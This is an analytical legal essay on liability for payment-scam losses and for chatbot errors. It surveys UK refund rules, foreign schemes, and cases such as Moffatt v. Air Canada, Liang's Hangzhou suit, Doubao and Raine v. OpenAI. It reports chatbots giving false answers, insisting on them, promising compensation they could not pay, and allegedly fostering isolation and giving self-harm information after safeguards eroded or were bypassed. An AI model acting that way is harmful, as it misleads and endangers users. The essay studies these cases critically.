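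UK Finance and Frontier disagree about 2025 mostly because they date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the payment took place, so many of the investment scams in UK Finance's 2025 figures happened before the refunds began. Timing is a less convincing explanation for 2026, because about 69 percent of the cases were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, and victims usually notice within weeks. UK Finance also counts international payments and larger companies, which may explain some of the increase. The fall in the first year looks real but may not have lasted.

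### Do refunds make people careless?

People may take less care over a risk if someone else will bear the cost, a problem economists call moral hazard. Before the scheme began, critics predicted that customers would pay strangers without checking, and that criminals would use the guarantee to reassure their targets. The regulator included the £100 excess and the gross negligence exception to address these concerns (Payment Expert, 2025).

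The argument is weak for someone like Helen, who thought she was helping her son and so did not weigh the risk of a scam against the chance of a refund. Deneuchatel would hardly have been more careful about a dying man's hospital bills if she had known that her bank would not refund her. Moral hazard requires a payer who suspects a scam and pays anyway. A shopper might do that with a half-price games console from an unknown seller, expecting the bank to refund most of the money if the console never comes.

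The low refusal rate is poor evidence that people have not become much less cautious, although the regulator cites it as such. The rate measures how often firms can prove gross negligence, which is a deliberately hard test. Firms told Frontier that they struggled to use the exception even when they thought a customer had been careless. The refusal rate could therefore be 3 percent even if customers were reckless.

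In a January 2025 survey, only 24 percent of consumers had heard of the refund rules, and only half of APP fraud victims asked for their money back. Consumers who don't know about the refunds can't rely on them. Firms rejected only 0.5 percent of claims by value because the customer had invented the fraud, although a few firms suspected more false claims than they could prove.

Only the increase in small purchase scams fits the objection. Their number began to rise again in the spring and summer of 2025, and the average loss was about £690 in the first half of 2026. Criminals may instead have moved to smaller sums because banks are less likely to stop them, and neither Frontier nor UK Finance has evidence to show which explanation is right. The problem could grow if more customers learn about the refunds. The excess is a reasonable protection against this, because £100 is a large part of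 a typical shopping loss but very little of a £50,000 loss. However, firms may waive it, and those that had signed the old code charged it in only 53 percent of cases.

Moral hazard applies to companies too. A bank that paid nothing when criminals opened accounts with it had little financial reason to look for them. Under the scheme, these firms have strengthened their checks on incoming money. Online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces still have no such incentive, because the scheme doesn't make them pay. According to UK Finance, 58 percent of APP cases and a third of the losses in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms, and telecoms networks accounted for 16 percent of cases and another third of the losses.

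UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds help victims without stopping fraud, and asks the communications regulator Ofcom to impose tougher duties on the largest platforms. Banks would gain from sharing the cost of refunds, and Frontier's results suggest that refunds did reduce fraud for a time. Still, a bank sees only the payment, while a platform may have carried the false advertisement or fake profile for months. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned to consult in December 2026 on collecting yearly data about the platforms fraudsters use, and on clearer guidance on the caution expected of payers. It expects to publish its decisions in May 2027.

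### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, sets a fixed order for who bears the loss from phishing, in which a victim enters their login on a fake website and the thief uses it to take money. The bank bears the whole loss if it failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending an immediate alert for each outgoing payment. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed in one of its own, such as blocking text messages that falsely carry a company's name, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

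This order has the advantage that nobody needs to judge how careless the victim was. But the framework excludes payments the victim ordered, so neither Helen nor Deneuchatel would get anything under it. It also doesn't require online platforms to pay anything.

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. The government chose banks, telecoms companies and certain digital platforms, including social media, as the first industries to be covered, but the duties apply to an industry only after the government formally designates it. Companies must then take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and the maximum fines exceed A$50 million. A victim can claim compensation from any company that failed in its duties, and an ombudsman can divide the sum between several companies. The government was still consulting on the detailed rules at the end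 of 2025.

If Helen lived in Australia, she would have to show that her bank or phone company had failed to meet its obligations, and she would know very little about what either had done. Consumer groups had campaigned for refunds on the British model for this reason. The British scheme doesn't require her to show this, but it leaves out the platforms.

The European Union's Payment Services Regulation combines parts of both approaches. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on its terms in November 2025. A bank must refund a customer in full if the fraudster posed as that bank, provided that the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. It must also cover losses if it failed to use proper fraud-prevention measures. A platform that was told about fraudulent content and did not remove it must repay banks that refunded the victims. These rules will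 not apply before 2027, because the agreement includes a transition period of well over a year after the law takes effect.

| Scheme | Status | Refund for a payer who ordered the transfer | Cost to online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | In force since October 2024 | Up to £85,000 for domestic transfers, unless the firm proves gross negligence | None |
| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | None | None |
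| Australia | Passed February 2025, with duties starting industry by industry | If a company failed in its duties | Fines and a share of compensation |
| European Union | Agreed November 2025, not applicable before 2027 | If the fraudster posed as the payer's bank, or the bank's fraud prevention fell short | Repaying banks, if the platform ignored a report of fraud |

The European rule on platforms may cover fewer cases than it seems to, because a platform owes money only to a bank that has refunded the customer. The man who deceived Deneuchatel posed as Brad Pitt, not her bank, so the bank would owe her nothing unless its own fraud prevention was at fault. Without a refund from the bank, Instagram would have nothing to repay, even if dozens of people had reported the fake account.

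Regulators can also act against platforms separately from any refund. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reported on 3 December that the European Commission was accusing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. A fine could give Meta a reason to remove such advertisements sooner, but the money would not go to people who had already paid scammers.

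## Trusting a company's chatbot: Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

Jake Moffatt lost several hundred dollars after relying on a false statement from the chatbot on Air Canada's own website. No fraudster was involved. The airline argued that the right answer was one click away, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that defence in February 2024. Courts in the United States and China have since expected people to be more suspicious of chatbots, though those cases differ from Moffatt's in several ways.

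### The bereavement fare

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers people who travel because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

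Moffatt also phoned an Air Canada employee, who said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed when to apply for it. Moffatt paid C$794.98 for a flight to Toronto and C$845.38 for the flight home, and applied for the discount on 17 November. The following February, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Air Canada still refused the refund and offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

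Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity is Rivers's paraphrase, though later accounts often quote it as the airline's own. He held that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on it.

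### Why Moffatt did not have to check

Moffatt had no lawyer and had not named a legal basis for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, they reasonably relied on the statement, and they lost money as a result.

Air Canada owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's policy, and Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

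The main dispute was whether Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on the "Bereavement travel" page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers "should have to double-check" one part of its website against another. A customer who followed the link would have found two contradictory rules and had no way to tell which one the airline would honour.

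The link is still Air Canada's best argument, since it was in the same message and Moffatt was about to spend more than C$1,600. But people follow a link when they want more detail, and the reply had already answered Moffatt's question. We can easily imagine Moffatt clicking it, just as we can imagine Ruth not connecting her client folder.

Rivers calculated that Moffatt should have paid C$979.48 for the two flights, including taxes and fees, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. With interest and the tribunal's fee, Air Canada owed C$812.02. The damages seem to be C$10 too low, because the two tickets add up to C$1,640.36 and Rivers used C$1,630.36.

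The decision is well known, but it gives other customers limited support. Small-claims decisions do not bind higher courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It relied on its tariff, which sets out its contract terms, without supplying the relevant part, and it gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Rivers mentions no warning that the chatbot might make mistakes, so he did not have to decide whether one would have protected the airline.

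### "Users can check for themselves"

Two German courts rejected comparable defences in May 2026. Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, belongs to two doctors known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Its website's chatbot described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery, a qualification they do not have. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the rest of the website never made this claim.

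A consumer organisation sued under German unfair competition law. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, as DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains. The court held the doctors responsible for the chatbot's answers, regardless of the data behind them, and banned the false claims. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the question was new.

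The Munich case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. One summary falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court classed the summaries as Google's own content, so the legal protection for search engines that list other people's pages did not apply (LG München I, 2026). According to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), the court also rejected the defences that "users can check for themselves" and that they generally know not to trust AI blindly. Google repeated the first defence in its response to the ruling (The Decoder, 2026, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*). It also announced an appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

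The defence that users could have checked the answer is weaker here than it was for Air Canada. Moffatt could have avoided the loss by clicking a link, but a publisher has no part in the exchange between Google and its users. Searchers' ability to verify a summary doesn't help the publisher if most of them don't.

### Walters v. OpenAI

An American judge gave more weight to warnings in a similar case, where the victim was again not the user. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was writing about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of fraud and embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the case, and he sued OpenAI for defamation.

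Judge Tracie Cason dismissed the claim on 19 May 2025 without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Her order, quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), said ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that Riehl admitted he had not believed the summary. The legal commentary *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that he checked the real complaint and never published the accusation.

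A warning matters in defamation because the claim depends on how readers understand a statement. Walters never saw or accepted OpenAI's warnings, but they could still affect whether Riehl thought less of him. But the case is poor evidence of how far a warning protects a company, because Riehl, the only known reader, was a journalist who had the complaint to check the summary against and did not believe it. If a reader had believed the summary and cancelled a contract with Walters, the judge would have had to decide whether warnings excuse a specific, false accusation of crime against a named person.

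Sixth Tone's *AI Hallucinates Flight Refund, Sparking Memes in China* reports that a Chinese court held Baidu liable in April 2026 after AI-generated results from its search engine falsely linked a lawyer to criminal offences. The lawyer complained repeatedly, but Baidu did not fully remove the claims. After the first complaint, Baidu could no longer argue that nobody can foresee every error.

### A chatbot that offered 100,000 yuan

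The leading Chinese ruling on chatbots that give users false answers favoured the company. In 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot generated replies insisting that it was right, offering him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information proved wrong, and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

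The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, though some reports date the ruling to January 2026. Neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court found the offer of money was not binding on anyone. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a promise of its own, the company had not programmed it to make this one, and Liang could not reasonably treat generated text as the company's commitment.

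Rivers and the Hangzhou court both started from the view that a chatbot has no legal standing. Rivers concluded that the chatbot's words were Air Canada's, while the Hangzhou court concluded that the chatbot's promise could not be attributed to anyone. The difference makes sense given what the companies had set up their chatbots to do. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about its services, whereas nobody had set up Liang's chatbot to settle compensation claims.

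Liang's other argument was that the false information had harmed him. The court classed the chatbot as a service, so he had to show that the company was at fault, whereas the maker of a defective product can be liable without fault. The company did not have to guarantee accuracy, because it could not check answers to unlimited questions on every subject. It did have to do two things:

- It had to tell users prominently that the content was AI-generated and might be wrong, with additional warnings when a question concerned personal safety or property.
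- It had to use the technical safeguards that were standard in the industry, and stronger ones for services such as healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship.

The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it provided evidence of its safeguards. Liang had not shown actual harm. He doubted the answer early on, so he is a poor example of someone who trusted a chatbot.

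### The Doubao refund

A dispute that began in May 2026 could test the same reasoning in a case where the user did trust the answer. According to Sixth Tone, a man reportedly cancelled a flight after Doubao, the AI assistant of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told him the cancellation fee was 5 percent, when it was actually 40 percent. When he complained, Doubao offered him 600 yuan and generated a "compensation agreement", but later replied that as an AI it could not transfer money. He then asked whether he needed a lawyer to sue, and Doubao told him he could win by himself. He wrote online that he had filed his lawsuit on 12 May, and no ruling appears to have followed.

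The Hangzhou ruling suggests that the 600-yuan promise will not bind ByteDance. His claim about the false fee is stronger than Liang's, because he acted on the answer and lost money. He would still have to prove that the company was at fault, and lawyers disagree about how much Doubao's warnings help it. Xie Jingwen (2026) interviewed several experts for *AI犯错，用户买单* ("AI errs, users pay"). Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute in Beijing, said that courts generally expect adults to verify AI answers and would probably consider a user careless for simply following one. The lawyer Yang Zhaoquan agreed that users now bear most of the risk, but said a company could be at fault if its AI gave a made-up version of official rules that anyone can look up, such as an airline's refund terms, and the company had no check in place.

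If the dispute concerned the airline's own chatbot, the customer would be in a better position, even in China. According to *AI客服承诺不实怎么办* ("What to do when AI customer service makes false promises") (Qi, 2026), the China Consumers Association treats what a company's customer-service chatbot tells people as part of the company's service. It does not regard answers from an unconnected general chatbot as the company's commitments, and tells consumers to confirm them through official channels. In one complaint to the association, a man paid a 2,000-yuan deposit on a used car after the seller's chatbot assured him that the price included the ownership transfer fee, but a salesperson then asked him for another 1,000 yuan to cover it.

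In Beijing Daily's *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (2026) ("Do promises by e-commerce chatbots count?"), Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at a Beijing court, explained when a chatbot's promises bind an online shop. A shop can be bound by a specific promise from its own chatbot, such as a full refund for goods damaged in transit. A vague reply such as "we will try to arrange something" does not bind it. A customer also cannot hold the shop fully responsible for an obvious error that they knew or should have known about.

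That last exception fits a case described in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in which a shop's chatbot gave a customer an 80 percent discount code that the checkout would not accept. The customer paid a deposit on a large order anyway and put the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. Moffatt had no such clue, because a 90-day refund deadline sounds like an ordinary airline rule.

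### What separates the outcomes

| User | Statement | Warning | Did the user doubt it? | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | An airline's chatbot on the airline's own fares | None mentioned in the decision | No | C$650.88 | Company paid |
| Riehl, the journalist in Walters | A general chatbot on a lawsuit | Repeated | Yes | None shown | Company won |
| Liang | A general chatbot on a university | On the welcome page, in the terms and in the chat | Yes | None shown | Company won |
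| Doubao's user | A general chatbot on an airline's fee | By the chat box and in the terms | Apparently not | About 600 yuan | No known ruling |

The decided cases cannot show which of these differences matters most, because Moffatt had almost everything in his favour while Walters and Liang had almost everything against them. All four answers were specific, so specificity does not explain the different outcomes. Doubao's user relied on a general chatbot with a visible warning, but he did trust its answer and suffered a real loss, so a ruling in his case would reveal more than the earlier ones.

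The company's relationship to the information is probably the best guide to who should pay. Air Canada wrote its refund policy and could have made its chatbot repeat it. The company behind Liang's chatbot did not run the university, and no reader would assume it spoke for the university. ByteDance is in between. It does not set airline fees, but people constantly ask Doubao about them. ByteDance could connect the assistant to the airlines' published rules or have it decline to quote a figure.

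### When a disclaimer is a fair warning

There is a good case for disclaimers on general chatbots. No company can yet stop its language model from sometimes giving false answers. Xie reports tests of 15 chatbots from late 2025 by a Chinese state research institute, in which about 80 percent had a citation error rate above 10 percent. The company also can't tell whether a user is asking out of curiosity or about to cancel a holiday. The user knows what is at stake and can quickly check the airline's website before cancelling. If companies had to pay for every wrong answer, they might charge more or stop answering useful questions. The Hangzhou court had a similar worry about holding back innovation.

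Schneier and Sanders accept that some AI services may not survive if companies are held liable for them. They argue that a company would be responsible for a human employee's mistakes, and that excusing the company when software makes the same mistakes would reward it for replacing the employee. This argument is convincing for an airline's customer service, but less so for a free general assistant. Many people use such an assistant knowing that it makes mistakes, and few would confuse it with an airline employee.

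A warning is fair if it lets users avoid the loss with reasonable effort. Doubao's notice says that AI content may be wrong and that users should verify it. Users can verify a cancellation fee because the airline publishes the rule. But the same notice appears above every answer, so it doesn't help them tell which answers are doubtful. British banks are not allowed to refuse a refund because a customer ignored a generic warning like this.

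Xie reports that a farmer sprayed a weedkiller mixture an AI had recommended and lost 10 hectares of sesame seedlings overnight. The Hangzhou court's standard would require a conspicuous warning when a question puts property at risk, such as an instruction to test the mixture on a few plants first. A farmer who ignored that warning would be largely to blame, but most of the fault should lie with the company if the only warning was a line of small print on every screen.

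Liang's conversation also shows a limit to what users can do. He questioned the chatbot's answer, as a careful person would, but the chatbot reaffirmed it. A warning to verify answers therefore helps only if users understand that they must check them outside the chatbot.

User agreements go further than warnings. Doubao's terms make users responsible for all consequences of acting on its answers, and Xie found that Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek also tell users to verify everything themselves. Companies also cite terms of use to defend against injury claims. Yang considers Doubao's notice a standard-form term that cannot remove all the company's legal responsibility. A clause deep in an agreement doesn't help users spot a false answer, so it mainly shifts the loss to them.

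A disclaimer that Air Canada's chatbot "may make mistakes" would also have left customers to find the airline's errors and pay for those they missed. Moffatt could have checked the fare rule only with Air Canada, which wrote the rule, built the website and could correct the chatbot. To use such a notice fairly, a company could link to the binding rule, state that it overrides the chatbot, and refund customers whom the chatbot misled before they could reasonably have seen the rule.

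Courts can divide a loss between the company and the user. California bars companies from blaming an autonomous AI for harm, but DLA Piper points out that they can still argue comparative fault. If a court applying comparative fault found both ByteDance and Doubao's user careless and put 40 percent of the fault on him, he would recover 360 of his 600 yuan. That seems fairer than full payment or none for someone who ignored a visible warning about a fee he could have looked up, and it would still give the company a reason to check its answers.

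## Chatbots accused of manipulation: Raine v. OpenAI and related suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that any cause was at least partly his misuse of the product. No court appears to have ruled on the dispute.

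Anyone in the United States who is having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

### What the parents claim

The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims and demands a jury trial. Two are for strict product liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for a defective product however careful it was, and two are for negligence. In each pair, one claim concerns ChatGPT's design and the other a failure to warn. The other three are a claim for unfair competition, a wrongful death claim for the parents' own loss, and a "survival action", which lets them pursue the claims Adam would have had if he had lived.

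The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information that helped him end his life. They also allege that it cut him off from people who loved him, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, his use of ChatGPT rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours a day by March 2025.

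The plaintiffs blame changes in OpenAI's rules for the model. From 2022 OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, it replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, which told ChatGPT to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care, though it still said the model must not encourage or enable self-harm.

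The family sees these changes as a way to keep users talking. A more charitable explanation is that abruptly ending a conversation may leave a person in crisis alone. The family's evidence about testing is stronger. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single messages, but 73.5 percent in the longer conversations that OpenAI used to evaluate its successor, GPT-5. The second test may also have been harder in other ways, but on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

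### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI called the death "a tragedy" in its filing of 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, OpenAI said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT was not the cause. The company said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Adam had also told the chatbot that he reached out to people around him and that they ignored him.

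In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expressed sympathy to the family and said the complaint had quoted parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December it reported that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. People who have not read the full transcripts cannot tell how well either side has summarised them.

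The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was trying "to find fault in everyone else" and was even blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

### Misuse and unauthorised use

In the central passage of its defence, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributes any harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", of which "unforeseeable" is the most important word.

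Standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb is misuse, but chair makers can expect it, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective. Someone who props up a car with the same chair and gets hurt will have much more trouble blaming the maker. In California, misuse defeats a product claim entirely only if the manufacturer proves that the misuse was too extraordinary to reasonably foresee. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the compensation, because the jury may count it as the user's share of the fault.

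OpenAI will struggle to prove that it could not foresee a distressed teenager talking to ChatGPT about suicide, since the Model Spec set out how the model should respond in such conversations. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in a version that took effect after Adam's death, forbid using its services to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. A ban like this is also evidence of foresight, because companies rarely forbid what they have not considered.

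OpenAI has a better argument if it defines the misuse more narrowly. It could say that it foresaw the subject but not a user who would persist after so many directions to seek help. The family replies that long, personal conversations were the normal use of a product that remembered earlier chats and had instructions to keep engaging. Whether OpenAI had authorised the use matters less, since manufacturers must design for foreseeable uses as well as permitted ones.

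### Breach of the terms by a minor

OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the terms also prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, and OpenAI cited a limitation of liability under which users agree not to "rely on output as a sole source of truth".

OpenAI can use these terms as a contractual defence only if the agreement is enforceable and covers the claim. In California, a minor can generally cancel a contract, and the heirs can do so if the minor dies. The wrongful death claim also belongs to the parents, who would say that they never accepted the terms themselves. California courts do not let a manufacturer use a limitation clause to avoid strict liability to an injured consumer. The passage about relying on output is closer to the disclaimers about errors that companies use when a chatbot gives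 a wrong answer. The Raines mainly complain about how ChatGPT treated their son's distress, and they do not say that he believed a false fact.

OpenAI could also use the breach as evidence that Adam was careless. But a rule about parental consent protects children only if the company checks their age or asks the parents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 point out that it rated its app as suitable for ages 12 or 13 and up. A company that markets an app to 13-year-olds should expect 16-year-olds to use it.

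OpenAI added parental controls after the Raine family sued, including alerts when it detects that a teenager may be in distress. The family could cite these to argue that a safer design was possible, although American courts often limit the use of later improvements to prove that the earlier product was defective.

### Bypassed safeguards

OpenAI also says that Adam violated its terms by getting around ChatGPT's protections. This resembles the defence of a machine maker whose customer removed the safety guard and lost a finger. The maker has a good case if removing the guard took unusual effort, but a much weaker one if customers often removed it because it came off easily.

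The family replies that ChatGPT was following its instructions. According to their amended complaint, OpenAI's Model Spec instructed it to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. If so, a user who gave an innocent reason for a dangerous question did not have to bypass a safeguard, because the model was instructed to accept the reason. OpenAI's admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations also helps the family, since it means they can fail without anyone bypassing them.

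The full transcripts should matter most on this point. They would support OpenAI if they show repeated, deliberate efforts to get past refusals, and the family if they show that the chatbot stopped refusing after many messages. Even deliberate efforts would not settle who was at fault, because a suicide safeguard is meant for people in crisis, and the crisis can lead them to try to get around it.

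### More than 100 directions to seek help

A company can defend against a failure-to-warn claim by showing that it gave an adequate warning, or that a better one would not have prevented the harm. ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, which is good evidence that it did not ignore his distress and makes it harder for the family to prove that one more message would have saved him.

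ChatGPT's directions to seek help are a weaker answer to the design claims. Under American product law, a warning generally does not excuse a dangerous design if the company could reasonably have used a safer one. The family argues that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation and alerted someone, rather than mentioning help and continuing. What ChatGPT wrote before and after each direction also matters more than the total number of directions, because Adam sent more than 300 messages on a single day in his last weeks.

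The same number also shows that the system repeatedly recognised the danger. The family can ask why OpenAI's software only repeated its advice, just as a bank customer might ask why the bank warned them of a scam and then sent the money anyway.

### Earlier risk factors and suicide as a cause

The family has to prove that ChatGPT was a cause of Adam's death. California law requires it to have been a "substantial factor", but not the only one. A defendant cannot escape liability by showing that the victim was unusually vulnerable, though it can argue that the harm would have happened anyway. OpenAI therefore needs the jury to believe that Adam's condition before he used ChatGPT explains his death. The family's own complaint includes a message in which he dated his suicidal thoughts to childhood, so the two sides disagree about what ChatGPT added.

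His use rose to nearly four hours a day. The teenager may have been growing dependent on the chatbot, as his family claims, or he may have been getting worse for other reasons and turned to it more often, or both.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and the death. A California appeal court set out the main exception in *Tate v. Canonica* in 1960. A negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence produced an impulse the person could not control, but not if the person could still understand and control the act. A defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

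Another exception applies to those with a special responsibility for the person, such as psychiatric hospitals and prisons. If the defendant's job was to prevent suicide, it makes little sense to say that a suicide breaks the chain of causation. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend this duty to church counsellors who were not therapists and had advised a young man before his suicide. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT was even less of a therapist than they were. The Raines could answer that the counsellors were accused of failing to refer the man to professional help, whereas they allege that a commercial product made the danger worse.

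According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, the negligence and wrongful death claims in such cases will likely depend on causation and the facts of each case. That makes it hard for a company to end a case early and for a family to predict the result of a trial.

### A child's fault, and other people's

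*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company also blames Adam for failing to heed warnings and take reasonable care, and other people for failing to respond to his distress. These arguments could reduce the family's compensation without defeating the claim.

California judges a child by what a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience would have done, so a jury would have to compare Adam with other 16-year-olds. An adult who ignored the same warnings could receive a larger share of the fault. The standard fits this case badly because it was made for accidents, such as a child running into the road, and carelessness is a poor description of a mental health crisis. Some American courts do not count a patient's self-harm as fault when a hospital had a duty to prevent it, but the Raines would have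 to persuade a court that OpenAI had taken on a similar duty. Under the Path Model, which ties blame to what a person could have prevented, Adam would deserve very little blame.

In California, a defendant can save a lot of money by blaming others. Defendants are jointly and severally liable for financial losses such as funeral costs, but each pays only its own percentage of non-financial losses such as the child's love and companionship, which are usually the largest part of the claim when a child dies.

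In a hypothetical case, a jury values a teenager's death at $1 million in financial losses and $9 million in other losses. It assigns 60 percent of the fault to a chatbot company, 30 percent to a therapist who ignored clear signs of danger, and 10 percent to the teenager. The company can owe $900,000 of the financial losses and $5.4 million of the other losses, or $6.3 million in total. If the jury had assigned 90 percent to the company and none to the therapist, the company would owe $9 million. A jury can assign fault only to people who were legally at fault, which usually excludes a friend who failed to notice the signs.

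### Immunity for online services and free speech

OpenAI also argues that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars the claims. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why someone defamed on a social network usually has to sue the person who posted the statement, not the network.

Section 230 would protect OpenAI only if the harmful text came from someone else. ChatGPT composes its own replies, though OpenAI could argue that they derive from other people's writing and the user's prompts. The Raines are suing over ChatGPT's design, and a federal appeals court allowed a similar claim in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where parents argued that a Snapchat feature displaying a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. No ruling has settled whether Section 230 protects chatbots,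 but it looks like one of OpenAI's weaker defences.

Companies have also argued that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots generate. A federal judge considered that defence in a case about another boy's death.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google in October 2024. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, comparing it with failed lawsuits over songs, films and video games and arguing that product liability law did not apply to a service or to ideas (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

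In 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and did not accept the free speech argument at that stage. She agreed that words and ideas are generally not products. In an earlier case, a court had dismissed a claim that the video game Mortal Kombat led a player to stab someone, because any harm came from the game's expressive content. But Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, since the harmful conversations were possible only because of its alleged design defects.

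This distinction helps the Raines because many of their claims are about OpenAI's design decisions. OpenAI can also use it to argue that the Raines' real objection is to what ChatGPT wrote. A Florida federal judge's ruling does not bind California's courts, and the Minnesota article notes that courts have usually regarded software as a service.

Judge Conway also allowed claims against Google as a component maker. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and substantially helped build its models into the app. A model supplier may therefore have to defend itself alongside the company that offers the app, at least if it helped integrate the model.

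Garcia said that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge found this sufficient for her claim about warnings to continue. A warning that only the child sees may therefore be inadequate, since a parent may be best able to act on it. The same reasoning could weaken OpenAI's reliance on its messages to Adam.

The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, with largely undisclosed terms. Judge Conway had ruled only that the claims could go forward, assuming Garcia's allegations were true. The case ended without a finding on whether the app caused the death or whether the boy was at fault.

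### The coordinated California cases

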